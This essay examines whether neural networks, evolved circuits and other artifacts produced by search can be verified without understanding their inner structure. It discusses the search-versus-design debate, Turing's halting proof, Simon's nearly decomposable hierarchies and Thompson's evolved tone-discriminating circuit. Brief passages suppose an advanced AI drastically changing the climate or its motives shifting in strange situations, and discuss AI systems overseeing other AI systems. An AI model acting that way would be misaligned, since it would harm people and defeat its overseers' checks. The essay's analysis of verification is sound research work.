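# Whether engineered artifacts produced by search can be verified without understanding their structure

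## What is being claimed, and what do search, design and verification mean?

In engineering, verification means establishing that a product meets its requirements. For most of history, people designed products part by part, and whoever checked one could ask what each part was for. Automatic search has since produced circuits, programs and above all neural networks that nobody put together that way. This raises the question of whether anyone can verify them without first working out their inner structure. Alex Flint argued in *Search versus design* (2020), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, that this is impossible for complex products.

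Flint's example is a program that sorts lists of integers. Someone who has never studied the computer science of sorting needs such a program, and a single wrong output will kill many living beings. The person could write a sorting routine by hand or train a neural network, a program whose many numerical weights are set by training rather than written by a programmer. The task is close to ideal for a network because the person knows exactly what it means for a list to be in order, can generate unlimited training examples, and knows the full range of possible inputs. But even if both programs passed every test in the same set, Flint would not stake lives on the network. Any amount of testing leaves infinitely many lists untried, including lists that are longer or contain larger integers than any tested.

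A checker can verify the hand-written routine by reasoning about its parts, as well as by testing it. One simple method is insertion sort, which *Insertion Sort, Correctly* (2024) compares to the way many people sort the cards in their hand. In the version in Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on proving programs correct, the routine has two short parts, called "insert" and "sort". "Insert" takes a number and a list that is already in order, and puts the number in front of the first element that is at least as large. "Sort" takes the first number off a list, sorts the rest, and inserts the number into the result. A checker can examine "insert" alone and confirm that it always returns an ordered list containing the old numbers and the new one. It follows that "sort" is correct, because an empty list is in order and each insertion keeps the list in order. This reasoning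 covers every list, including lists far longer than any in the tests.

To reach the same confidence in the network, Flint would want to "decompose it and understand it piece by piece". He would study the weights layer by layer, watch integers pass through, and write fragments of pseudocode for larger and larger pieces. He would then ask whether the resulting algorithm was correct.

Researchers have since run experiments similar to this thought experiment. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to sort lists of 16 different integers. Each network had two attention layers, which determine which numbers in the list it draws on next. The trained networks sorted random lists of that length with 100% accuracy. When the team removed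 the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly while the accuracy of others fell to almost zero, so networks with identical scores had been using two different procedures.

The networks that used both layers could also sort much longer lists. Those that relied on the first layer alone could not, and even at the training length they failed on shuffled runs of consecutive integers, such as 41 to 56. A random test would almost never include such a run, because only 241 of the about 10<sup>25</sup> sets of sixteen numbers from 1 to 256, a range the team used, are consecutive. The failure on long lists disappeared, however, when the team gave each layer two attention heads (units that work in parallel) instead of one.

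Older results are also mixed. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, trained networks on lists of up to 20 numbers. Accuracy was perfect at those lengths but below 1% on lists of 100. Also training a network to name the next-larger element raised accuracy on lists of 100 to over 92%. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023), networks trained on lengths of 35 or more did well on lists of 50.

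### Search and design

On the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, an artifact is an object that someone makes intentionally for a purpose. This can include software as well as hammers and aircraft.

Search produces an artifact by generating many candidates, scoring them automatically and keeping the best. In a small example from *Supplement to why AI alignment could be hard*, the search starts with a random strategy for tic-tac-toe, changes a few moves at random until a version beats the original, and repeats from there. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is a more directed search of the same kind. It calculates how to change all the weights slightly to reduce the error on a batch of examples, makes those changes, and repeats with the next batch. Gatmiry and colleagues trained their sorting networks for 60,000 such rounds, with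 4,096 lists in each. Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017) describes this as a new way of programming, in which the human states a goal and sketches the skeleton of the program, and the computer searches possible programs for one that works.

Design means making an artifact by assembling parts whose behaviour the maker can describe. Designers also use trial and error, which Flint includes in a model with two alternating activities.

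Construction means putting materials together until something works. Factorization means reshaping the result so that it can be described simply and accurately. A programmer may begin with one long function, get the basics running, and then split off a chunk that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. The programmer can then forget the chunk's details and remember only its inputs and outputs. Factorization therefore limits how much anyone has to hold in mind. With too little of it, the work comes to resemble a house in which people have strung new cables for years without removing the old ones. Dividing up a system before building any of it is the opposite mistake, because construction supplies evidence about the materials, and without that evidence the divisions rest on guesses.

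Flint calls the account a "story", and a helpful story has to be both simple and accurate. A story is simple if a person can grasp it easily, which is different from being short. Many people find a set of linked database tables easier to understand than the algebraic notion of a ring, although the definition of a ring takes only a few lines. A story is accurate if someone can treat the artifact as if it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised.

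Flint recorded a case from his own work in which his simple story about a system was inaccurate. He was writing a script to manage projects on Google's cloud service when the service returned an error code that by convention means "forbidden", so he spent some time changing how the script logged in. But the service also returned that code for projects that did not exist yet.

An abstraction layer is an artifact together with a helpful story about it. One example is the database program Postgres, which lets a programmer store a "row" in a "table" and get it back later without knowing which bits sit where in the computer's memory. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction between the parts and the whole. Flint gives the example of a car, which has a simple story for the driver. The owner's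 manual gives another story for the engine, and the engine's parts have their own.

The limit on construction is needed because some "glue" always joins the parts. A user can ignore the glue, but anyone who wants to know how the whole works has to understand it. If each level contains a limited amount, a checker can work down through the levels, examining no more than a fixed amount at a time.

A network that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of cats meets the first definition but not the second. It has a simple story, which is that it takes an image and outputs a label with a probability. But in 2020 Flint knew of no way to divide such a network into crisp subsystems with their own stories.

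He expected this because, on his model, search consists only of construction. It builds, scores and adjusts candidates, but never reshapes them to make them easier to understand. First, the great majority of valid Python programs are too tangled for any software company to accept, and he presumes that well-organised settings of a network's weights are just as rare. Even a search that started from such a setting would probably drift away from it, unless something in the training kept it there. Second, search selects candidates by score, and a tangled one can score as well as a tidy one. Flint puts trees and human bodies in the same class. They do have subsystems, perhaps because a genome can store only so much information, yet people have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand them.

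### The argument in four steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Tests alone cannot justify trust in a complex artifact.
2. Where tests fall short, trust comes from checking the artifact's parts and the stories about them.
3. Search has no reason to produce parts that such stories fit.
4. So nobody can justifiably trust a complex artifact that comes out of search.

The tests in the first step are black-box tests, which check only an artifact's outputs on chosen inputs. Flint accepts them for simple artifacts. For the second step he gives two examples from practice, the approval of new aircraft and a programmer copying code from a website. The third step is about decomposable structure, a division into parts that people can understand and check mostly one at a time. An artifact is opaque if nobody can describe its inner workings in a way that helps to check it. Flint expects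 complex products of search to be opaque by default.

He states the conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. In one passage he writes that people have "no way to establish trust" in what search produces, beyond black-box testing, and in another that establishing trust without knowing how the thing works is "very difficult". One complex, opaque artifact that had been verified well would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

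The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third step alone. Even if nothing in the search process favours orderly parts, a given product may still have them, or people may be able to find or add them later. Flint relies mainly on the counting argument here, and also on the slow progress of attempts to take trained networks apart. He does not regard the situation as permanent. He proposes automating design so that computers produce artifacts and their stories together, and mentions modified machine learning as one possible route. His criticism is therefore aimed at search as people usually practise it, with performance as the only score.

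### What "understanding" can mean

The argument depends on the phrase "understanding how it works", which covers at least four kinds of knowledge. The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues show how much these kinds can differ.

- **Knowing the behaviour** means knowing which outputs follow from which inputs. The team knew, before looking inside, that the networks sorted random lists of 16 correctly.
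- **Knowing how to use the interface** means knowing what to supply and how to read the result. A user of these networks has to enter a list without duplicates, followed by a separator mark, and then read off the sorted numbers one at a time.
- **Knowing the parts and how they combine** means being able to say what each part contributes. In the networks that use both attention layers, the first mostly deals with cases where the next number is close to the current one, and the second takes over as the gap widens.
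- **Knowing why the whole works** means being able to explain why those parts, joined in that way, give the right answer, and for which inputs. For insertion sort the explanation is the short argument that starts from the empty list. For the networks the team has a hypothesis, which experiments on the attention layers support: the first layer passes the second a rough upper limit for the next number, so that the second has fewer candidates to choose from.

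A person can have any of the first three without the last. Flint accepts that people know how to use the network that labels dogs and cats, but denies that they know its parts. His second step requires knowledge of both the parts and the glue, which comes close to knowing why the whole works. A critic who replies that people trust many things they do not understand may be using "understand" in a less demanding sense.

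### Meeting a specification and having the right one

A specification is a statement of what an artifact must do, precise enough to check the artifact against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses the philosopher Raymond Turner's idea that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". This means that if an artifact doesn't match its specification, the fault is normally in the artifact, whereas a description that doesn't match the thing it describes needs correcting.

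The specification for sorting in *Software Foundations* has two clauses: the output must be in order, and it must be a rearrangement of the input. Without the second clause, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports less extreme failures, in which small models asked to sort a list returned numbers that were never in it.

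Verification establishes that the artifact meets its specification. The international standard definition, given in NIST's glossary entry *verification*, requires objective evidence that the product fulfils its stated requirements, but does not prescribe a kind of evidence. *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, in NASA's handbook, allows tests, analysis, inspection and demonstration, alone or in combination. Neither source requires the verifier to understand the artifact's structure. If verifying complex artifacts does require this understanding, as Flint holds, it must be because sufficient evidence cannot be obtained otherwise.

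Checking whether the specification itself is right is a separate task, which engineers call validation. The entry *validation* (2024) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, describes it as gaining confidence that the correct system was built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone app that should filter out annoying calls from call centres. Its specification might require the app to keep a list of known numbers, update it every few days and block any call from a number on it. An app could meet this specification and still let through calls from a call centre that got a new number that morning.

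No proof can show that a specification captures what people want, because what they want begins as an informal idea. Software Foundations recommends writing the specification in two different ways and proving that they agree, which makes a mistake in either less likely. For example, one version of "in order" compares only neighbouring numbers, and another compares every pair.

Flint's example isolates the problem of verification well because sorting, unusually, leaves little doubt about what the right answer is. Nobody has an equally precise definition of the right answer for pictures of dogs and cats. There are only pictures that people have labelled, so a verifier would first have to decide what to require of the network on all the others.

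## Why would trust in an artifact depend on understanding it?

Flint's second step is that trust in a complex artifact comes from checking its parts and the stories about them. This needs a reason, because people often know that a machine works without knowing how. Knowing how it works helps in at least three ways that are hard to achieve otherwise.

Understanding an artifact helps people predict how it will behave in conditions nobody has tried. Flint's script for managing cloud projects used a loop to check repeatedly whether Google's service had finished creating a project. Flint gave the loop a time limit because it might otherwise have run forever. Someone who has only run the script has seen it stop when the service reports that the project is ready, but someone who has read the loop also knows that it will stop if that report never comes, even if this has never happened.

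Understanding also lets a reader notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. Flint's essay reproduces a short list of rules from the work of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models simple enough to read. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The list might be as accurate as its specification required, but anyone who reads the first rule can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man who has never committed an offence, because of his age and sex, and can object. A tester could discover the same thing about an opaque model by giving it pairs of inputs that differ only in sex, but would first have to think to test the effect of sex.

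The third job is locating a fault so that someone can repair it. Timsort, a sorting routine written for Python in 2002 and later adopted in Java, finds stretches of a list that are already in order and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the stretches in a stack, with the newest on top. Each length is supposed to be greater than the sum of the two above it. The lengths then grow so quickly towards the bottom that a few dozen places are enough for even a huge list. After adding a stretch, the routine merged neighbours until the rule seemed to hold, but it checked only the top few lengths.

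The computer scientists de Gouw and de Boer found a gap when they tried to prove formally that the Java version was correct. Suppose the stack holds 120, 80, 25 and 20, which obeys the rule, and a stretch of 30 arrives. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, the routine merges 25 and 20 into 45, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. The check on the top three passes, because 80 is more than 45 + 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, and the routine doesn't check that far down. Enough of these breaches can make a very long list overflow the stack and crash the program. Once the team knew which step failed, they could fix it by checking one more length, and de Gouw and de Boer report that Python's developers quickly applied the fix.

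Timsort is awkward evidence for Flint, though. It was a designed artifact with a clear explanation, and readers felt they understood it, but for more than ten years they didn't notice that the explanation was wrong. Checking the explanation against the code one step at a time did help, and this was possible because the explanation had definite parts. The maker of a trained network can add a failing example to the training data and train again, but has no comparable way to see whether this removed the cause of the failure or only fixed that example.

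### Story or evaluation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Flint by asking whether an artifact works because of the story of how it works, as in design, or because of the evaluation, as in search. A bridge stands because an engineer calculated what its beams would carry. A network labels dogs correctly because training moved it away from versions that labelled them badly. This difference affects how far we can expect the success to extend. The engineer's calculation covers loads the bridge has not yet carried, while the network's training score covers the pictures in the training set and, with luck, others like them.

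Christiano didn't think search and design were cleanly separate. Most practical artifacts work because of both, since someone designs a thing, tests it and needs a few more attempts. Many also work because they resemble earlier things that worked. Stories come from some mixture of search and design too, and human designers probably search through possibilities in their heads without noticing.

The same difficulty in separating search from design came up in a discussion of *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*. One participant considered whether AlphaZero is a hybrid of the two, since it learned board games by playing itself but also uses a hand-written method for looking ahead. The participant objected that OpenAI Five, a program for playing a video game, would then be a hybrid too, because people designed the algorithm that trained it. By that standard, almost nothing would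 count as pure search.

Christiano's more damaging objection was to Flint's proposed remedy of producing artifacts and stories together. Even if a computer searches for a model and a helpful story about it at the same time, the story isn't the reason the model works. He wrote that the result "might be similarly bad" from a safety perspective.

Flint answered that he had never thought the story made the artifact work. An air conditioner doesn't run because of its manual, and somebody may have written the manual after the machine was finished. The manual is still useful if it accurately describes how the machine works. He also thought trial and error in design differs from a training step. When his code fails, he usually learns about a general kind of failure, such as negative numbers on a command line looking like option flags, and he corrects his story as well as his code.

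However, he agreed with Christiano about joint search. An algorithm that searches over pairs of artifacts and stories cannot determine whether a story is faithful. It can score how convincing a story is, or how well the story predicts outputs on the cases it tries, but neither score establishes that the story holds in the remaining cases. Flint concluded that the process would have to build the artifact piece by piece and the story alongside it, "or something else entirely". This is a considerable concession, because his hope for automated design now depends on a kind of process he could describe only loosely. Modified search, which his essay had listed as one possible route, looks much less promising.

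### Does every output have to be right?

Another commenter disliked the sorting example, in which one wrong output kills many living beings. This commenter would choose the network over a human sorter if it had passed several million tests and the inputs in use would resemble those in the tests, but would prefer a system in which no single wrong output is catastrophic. The commenter argued that if a system's safety depended on a person sorting perfectly, the sensible response would be to design a different system, and that the same holds when a network does the sorting. Nuclear reactors and factories already rely on fallible people.

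Flint admitted that the requirement was unrealistic and called it a bad choice of toy problem. But he maintained that some conditions must hold at every moment. For example, no action of an advanced AI system should push the temperature of the Earth's atmosphere outside the range people can survive. He argued that to be sure of a condition like that, one has to look inside the system. He also doubted that engineers can easily build systems that tolerate the failure of any part. A programmer relies on addition, on the function that finds the larger of two numbers, and on the function that appends an item to a list, and seldom has a backup for any of them.

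The commenter doubted that the atmosphere resembles the sorting case, because an AI system would probably change the climate drastically only if it meant to. The concern would then be that the system's motives might change in some strange situation, which is also a risk with human assistants. But the commenter accepted that AI systems should meet a higher standard than human assistants, though not perfection in every output, because people will probably hand them more and more decisions, so their errors will do more harm.

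I take the commenter to have won the point about most engineering. -

Engineers need much less than a full account of the mechanism when they can accept a known failure rate and catch the failures. Flint's argument still holds for conditions that must never fail, and for whatever catches the failures.

### Things that worked before anyone knew why

One commenter raised a different objection, that engineering by search is old and only its automation is new. People have bred plants and animals for about 10,000 years with very little design. The smallpox vaccine came before anyone had a clear idea of a virus, and drug development still involves more search than design. Flint had made a similar point in his answer to Christiano, agreeing that a company's product seems to go through a kind of local search as it changes over the years.

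People could see that Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796 protected them, which justified trusting it against smallpox without understanding it, but justified very little beyond that. According to Works in Progress' *The golden age of vaccine development*, many people believed that the vaccine worked by using up nutrients in the body that smallpox needed. In fact it worked because infection with cowpox happens to protect against smallpox. The wrong explanation gave no guidance on what to try next, and almost a century passed before anyone worked out how to make vaccines against other diseases.

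The philosopher Alex London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy shown in careful trials can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. London adds that medical theories have often been incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can be a worse guide than a careful trial. He also concludes that regulators should limit a machine-learning system to the tasks it has been tested on.

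The record London requires therefore comes from a trial of the product in its intended use. It doesn't depend on long familiarity, so a new artifact can have one, as a new drug does before it goes on sale. But such a trial is possible only if somebody can see whether each patient got better and if individual failures are tolerable while it runs, so a trial can't be used to find out whether a system ever causes a catastrophe. The product must also stay the same after the trial. Each new batch of aspirin contains the same molecule, but a retrained network has different weights and is therefore a new artifact. The commenter who raised the history of drugs also said that because drug development relies on search, it is hard to know whether to trust a drug, and doctors may have to try several on each patient.

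### Opaque to whom?

Someone may yet discover how lithium works. Other artifacts may be beyond anyone's understanding, and two comments on Flint's essay show the difference.

The first imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton. Engineers designed every part, but Newton would understand little about them without documentation or knowledge of earlier devices. Flint replied that whether an artifact can be understood depends on the artifact and its documentation together. With all the necessary background reading, Newton could learn how a smartphone works in under 30 years, since some people alive today learned it before they turned 30.

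The second comment was about networks that turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. The commenter suspected that any good solution must contain more information about horses and zebras than a person can take in at once. If so, a person could understand each small piece and the general training method without grasping the whole.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys had named both situations in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Newton's smartphone is opaque only in the first sense. The zebra network would be essentially opaque if the commenter is right. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations,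 which run through far too many steps for anyone to follow. Under his definition, even a long record of success does not make a process less opaque, but the definition leaves open whether such a record could justify trust anyway.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that it can. Their position, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. People were entitled to trust their eyes before anyone understood the retina. In the same way, Durán and Formanek hold, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

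- verification and validation, which for a simulation mean checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that different models share
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the knowledge of experts

A new artifact can have some of this evidence from the start. Its makers can compare its outputs with measurements, or train several networks from different starting points and see whether they agree. But a new artifact has no history of its own, so they have to rely on the history of similar artifacts. A new simulation may use a numerical method that has worked in hundreds of earlier ones. For a new network, they can use the record of other networks trained the same way, but such a record would have hidden the differences among the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues, only some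 of which could handle longer lists.

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem for reliabilism. Every process belongs to many categories, some more reliable than others, and reliabilists need a reason to pick one. Knowing how an artifact works can provide that reason. For example, an engineer who knows that two simulations use the same solver has grounds for applying the record of one to the other. Two of the four sources also require some understanding, since experts have to know something about the system, and checking a program against its equations usually means reading it. Durán and Formanek make a good case that full transparency is unnecessary, but they do not show that a record can justify trust without any understanding.

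### Is checking easier than making?

Trials and track records both assume that someone can tell a good result from a bad one. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argued that many people expect this to be the easy part because they generalize from a biased sample of problems, such as passwords, which are easier to check than to guess. The same expectation is common in the theory of computation, in discussions of a class called NP, roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that some NP problems are hard to solve, but this implies only that checking is easier than solving for some of the problems that are easy to check.

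Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word is enough. But no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

The standard proof, which goes back to Alan Turing, starts by assuming that a checker can always correctly determine whether a program halts. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if the result is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's result about it is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

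Some programs are still easy to check despite the proof, such as a single line that prints a word. A maker can write only programs that obviously halt, but an inspector who must rule on any program can't restrict the task in this way. Someone writing insertion sort, for example, can choose a form that makes the argument for correctness short. Training that rewards only the score does not select for such a form, so whoever inspects the result must work with whatever form it has.

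Christiano replied that an inspector can usually refuse an artifact that is too hard to check. An inspector who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one barely over six inches would need very fine instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that looks for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, he can say "try again". This is a good answer when the maker can offer something easier to check. It helps less when a search produces only opaque candidates, because the next one will be as hard to check as the last.

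Another reader defended the original intuition in its technical form. If the yes-or-no question is fixed and any valid method of proof is allowed, checking a proof cannot be harder than finding one, because the checker can ignore the proof on offer and run the finder's own procedure. That is correct, but in Wentworth's example the maker also chooses which program the question is about, and this choice makes the maker's job easy.

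Christiano said that people find it easier to review papers than to write them, and often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth answered that reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that if missing a mistake meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. He argued that checking gets hard when a claim covers all possible inputs, especially when an adversary may be looking for whatever the checker will miss. Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

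Christiano and Wentworth came closest to a testable disagreement over software security. Christiano granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code contains a weakness, since an attacker can hide one in a single place while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that once someone points out a real weakness, others can quite easily confirm it, so AI systems could help people oversee other AI systems. He asked for a case in which even a correct accusation is hard to confirm. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, and pointed to juries, which often fail to follow a sound criticism of a lawyer's argument. Christiano thought one could still look for accusations that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. He had looked at entries in a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople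 could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after someone explained them. That supports his view for small programs whose parts people can read, but it is weaker evidence about a network, where there may be no line of code to point to.

Wentworth had made a related point earlier in 2022 about flaws that buyers don't know to look for. His example was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which uses some of the room's air to carry heat out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks in to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Buyers still gave single-hose machines high ratings, because they could feel cold air coming out of the front and had no reason to think about the air coming in under the door. The right to return faulty goods doesn't help buyers who never learn of the fault.

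Critics replied that he had exaggerated the flaw. They estimated that it reduces efficiency by about 20–30%, which is significant, but the machines still cool rooms. Christiano remarked that he can tell whether software is useful to him more easily than he can write it. The buyers were likewise right that their machines were useful, but many missed the defect. Someone who knows how an air conditioner moves heat can spot it by counting the hoses, before switching the machine on.

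## Do artifacts produced by search lack separable parts?

Flint's third step is that nothing about search favors separable parts. He bases this mainly on the argument that tangled arrangements vastly outnumber tidy ones. The social scientist Herbert Simon had reached nearly the opposite conclusion 58 years earlier, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that blind trial and error, including biological evolution, tends to produce things with separable parts because it arrives at them much sooner.

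### Why subassemblies come first

Simon's argument starts with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers telephone them often. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

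Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption, which has a probability of 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora needs unbroken runs of only ten parts, and each has a probability of 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90 in 100. He has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he rarely has to repeat one. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long. That estimate leaves out the time Hora spends on the units he finishes. With that time included, Tempus still needs about 2,000 times as long.

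The same reasoning applies when nobody is assembling anything on purpose. If molecules meet at random, most combinations fall apart before the next piece arrives, but a few are stable enough to become building blocks. A large structure that can form from stable smaller ones will therefore appear far sooner than one that needs all its pieces to come together at once. Simon didn't take the numbers seriously as biology, but he concluded that among possible complex forms, hierarchies "are the ones that have the time to evolve".

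Simon called many of these hierarchies *nearly decomposable*. In such a system, the parts inside each subsystem affect one another strongly, while the subsystems affect one another only weakly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, but the rooms take days to reach the same temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. An inspector could study each room almost by itself, then study how the rooms exchange heat while ignoring the cubicles. Flint's method of checking an artifact level by level requires roughly this kind of structure.

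Simon even accepted the premise of Flint's counting argument. He wrote that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all thinkable systems, yet they are common in nature. Both can be true because evolution doesn't pick at random from all possible systems. To predict what a search will produce, one has to know which arrangements its steps can reach.

Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, the burglar can set the dials one by one and needs about 500. The clicks help because the right position for one dial doesn't depend on the others. A search that improves its candidates in small steps can likewise make quick progress on a problem that splits into independent pieces.

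However, the watchmaker argument depends on unfinished work falling apart, which doesn't happen when a neural network is trained. All the weights are present from the first step, and training can stop and resume without losing anything, so stable subassemblies have no obvious advantage. Simon also acknowledged that people might find hierarchies everywhere because they fail to notice or understand whatever isn't hierarchical. He thought evolution explained at least half of the pattern, but he left open how much was due to the observer.

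### A circuit with missing wires

The best evidence for Flint's premise is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex made by artificial evolution, a form of search that makes new candidates by randomly changing copies of the best earlier ones. The circuit had to distinguish between two tones, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*).

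An engineer would normally use a clock or an external timing component for this, but Thompson allowed neither. He used a 10 × 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with a grid of simple cells. Loading a string of bits sets the cells' functions and connections, and this corner took 1,800 bits to configure. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure periods far longer than the reaction time of any of its parts.

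The search began with 50 random strings. Thompson's equipment loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 were mixed and mutated copies of good strings. The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. At first, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the only remaining fault was a rapid flicker during one of the tones, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

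To find the working parts, Thompson wrote a program that fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them, and fixing one of them disrupted it severely. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. The wiring diagram was, in Flint's terms, a simple but inaccurate story about the circuit, and an engineer relying on it would have removed these cells as useless.

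Designers of digital chips try to prevent such effects by dividing a circuit into parts, restricting how the parts can interact, and letting every signal settle to 0 or 1 before another part uses it. Thompson's search had no such rules, and any physical effect that helped could raise a circuit's score.

The circuit also depended on temperature and on which piece of silicon it used. It worked over a range of about 10°C, the range the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. Loading the best string into another region of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, but another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

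Some of this fragility came from the test conditions. A search that tests each candidate on one chip at nearly one temperature cannot distinguish a circuit that works in general from one that works only under those conditions. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. This would reward circuits that tolerate such differences, but it would not directly reward circuits that people can divide into separate parts.

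Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later worked out much of how the circuit worked. They first drew a logic diagram that treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, though they knew this was not quite true, and divided it into three parts, A, B and C. A high input breaks all the feedback loops in A and B, and both parts come to rest within 20 billionths of a second. Part C holds the output steady. When the input drops, A begins to oscillate, and the start of the oscillation depends on how long the input was high. B and C turn that difference into a steady output. The cells that had seemed unconnected lie on or next to the routes that carry signals from A to the other parts, and they adjust the timing of those signals.

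This explanation had a central gap. The input stays high for 500 millionths of a second with the slow tone and 50 millionths with the fast one. Something must retain a trace of the difference, but the two researchers could find no activity in the circuit while the input was high. They measured its power consumption, routed internal signals to the outside of the chip, and built a detector for very short pulses. They also simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate small chips, but neither version worked. They guessed that electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon.

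Some circuits behave well for a long time and then suddenly change, which the brief tests in a search can't reveal. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit returned to a fixed state every time the input went high, which made such a delayed failure very unlikely. They needed only a partial account of the mechanism to show this, but getting even that for 32 cells took specialists a lot of work.

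### What makes a search produce modules

Thompson was not surprised by the tangled layout, because nothing in how the strings described the circuit favoured modules, which are clusters of parts with many connections among themselves and few to the rest. Cells and animals have many modules, but simulated evolution usually produces few, so biologists have used similar simulations to find out what favours them.

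In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tried changing the goal during the search. According to *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post about their work, logic circuits evolved to compute one fixed function were highly non-modular. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between functions made from the same smaller problems, and this produced modular circuits. For example, one goal might be to report whether the inputs differ in both of two pairs, and the other to report whether they differ in at least one. A circuit with a separate module for each pair can adapt to the new goal by changing only the part that combines the two results, while a non-modular circuit may need changes throughout.

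Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations, described in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. They also used the model to suggest why evolution can be much faster under these changing goals than under a constant one. But the goals have to keep sharing the same smaller problems, and nobody knows how often natural environments change this way.

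Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether modules could arise as a side effect of limiting connections, even when the goal never changes. Limiting connections helps an animal because it has to grow its nerve fibres, supply them with energy and wait for signals to travel along them.

Their simulated networks took a grid of eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and a network had to detect whether there was an object on both sides. One set of 50 trials selected networks only for correct outputs over all 256 possible images. Another set also favoured networks with shorter connections, although connection length affected selection only a quarter of the time. The team measured modularity by dividing each network into the best clusters they could find and comparing the number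 of connections inside the clusters with the number expected by chance. They compared the two sets after 25,000 generations. In further trials, they took networks with perfect scores and changed the task from detecting an object on both sides to detecting one on either side, or the reverse.

| | Selected for performance only | Selected for performance and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
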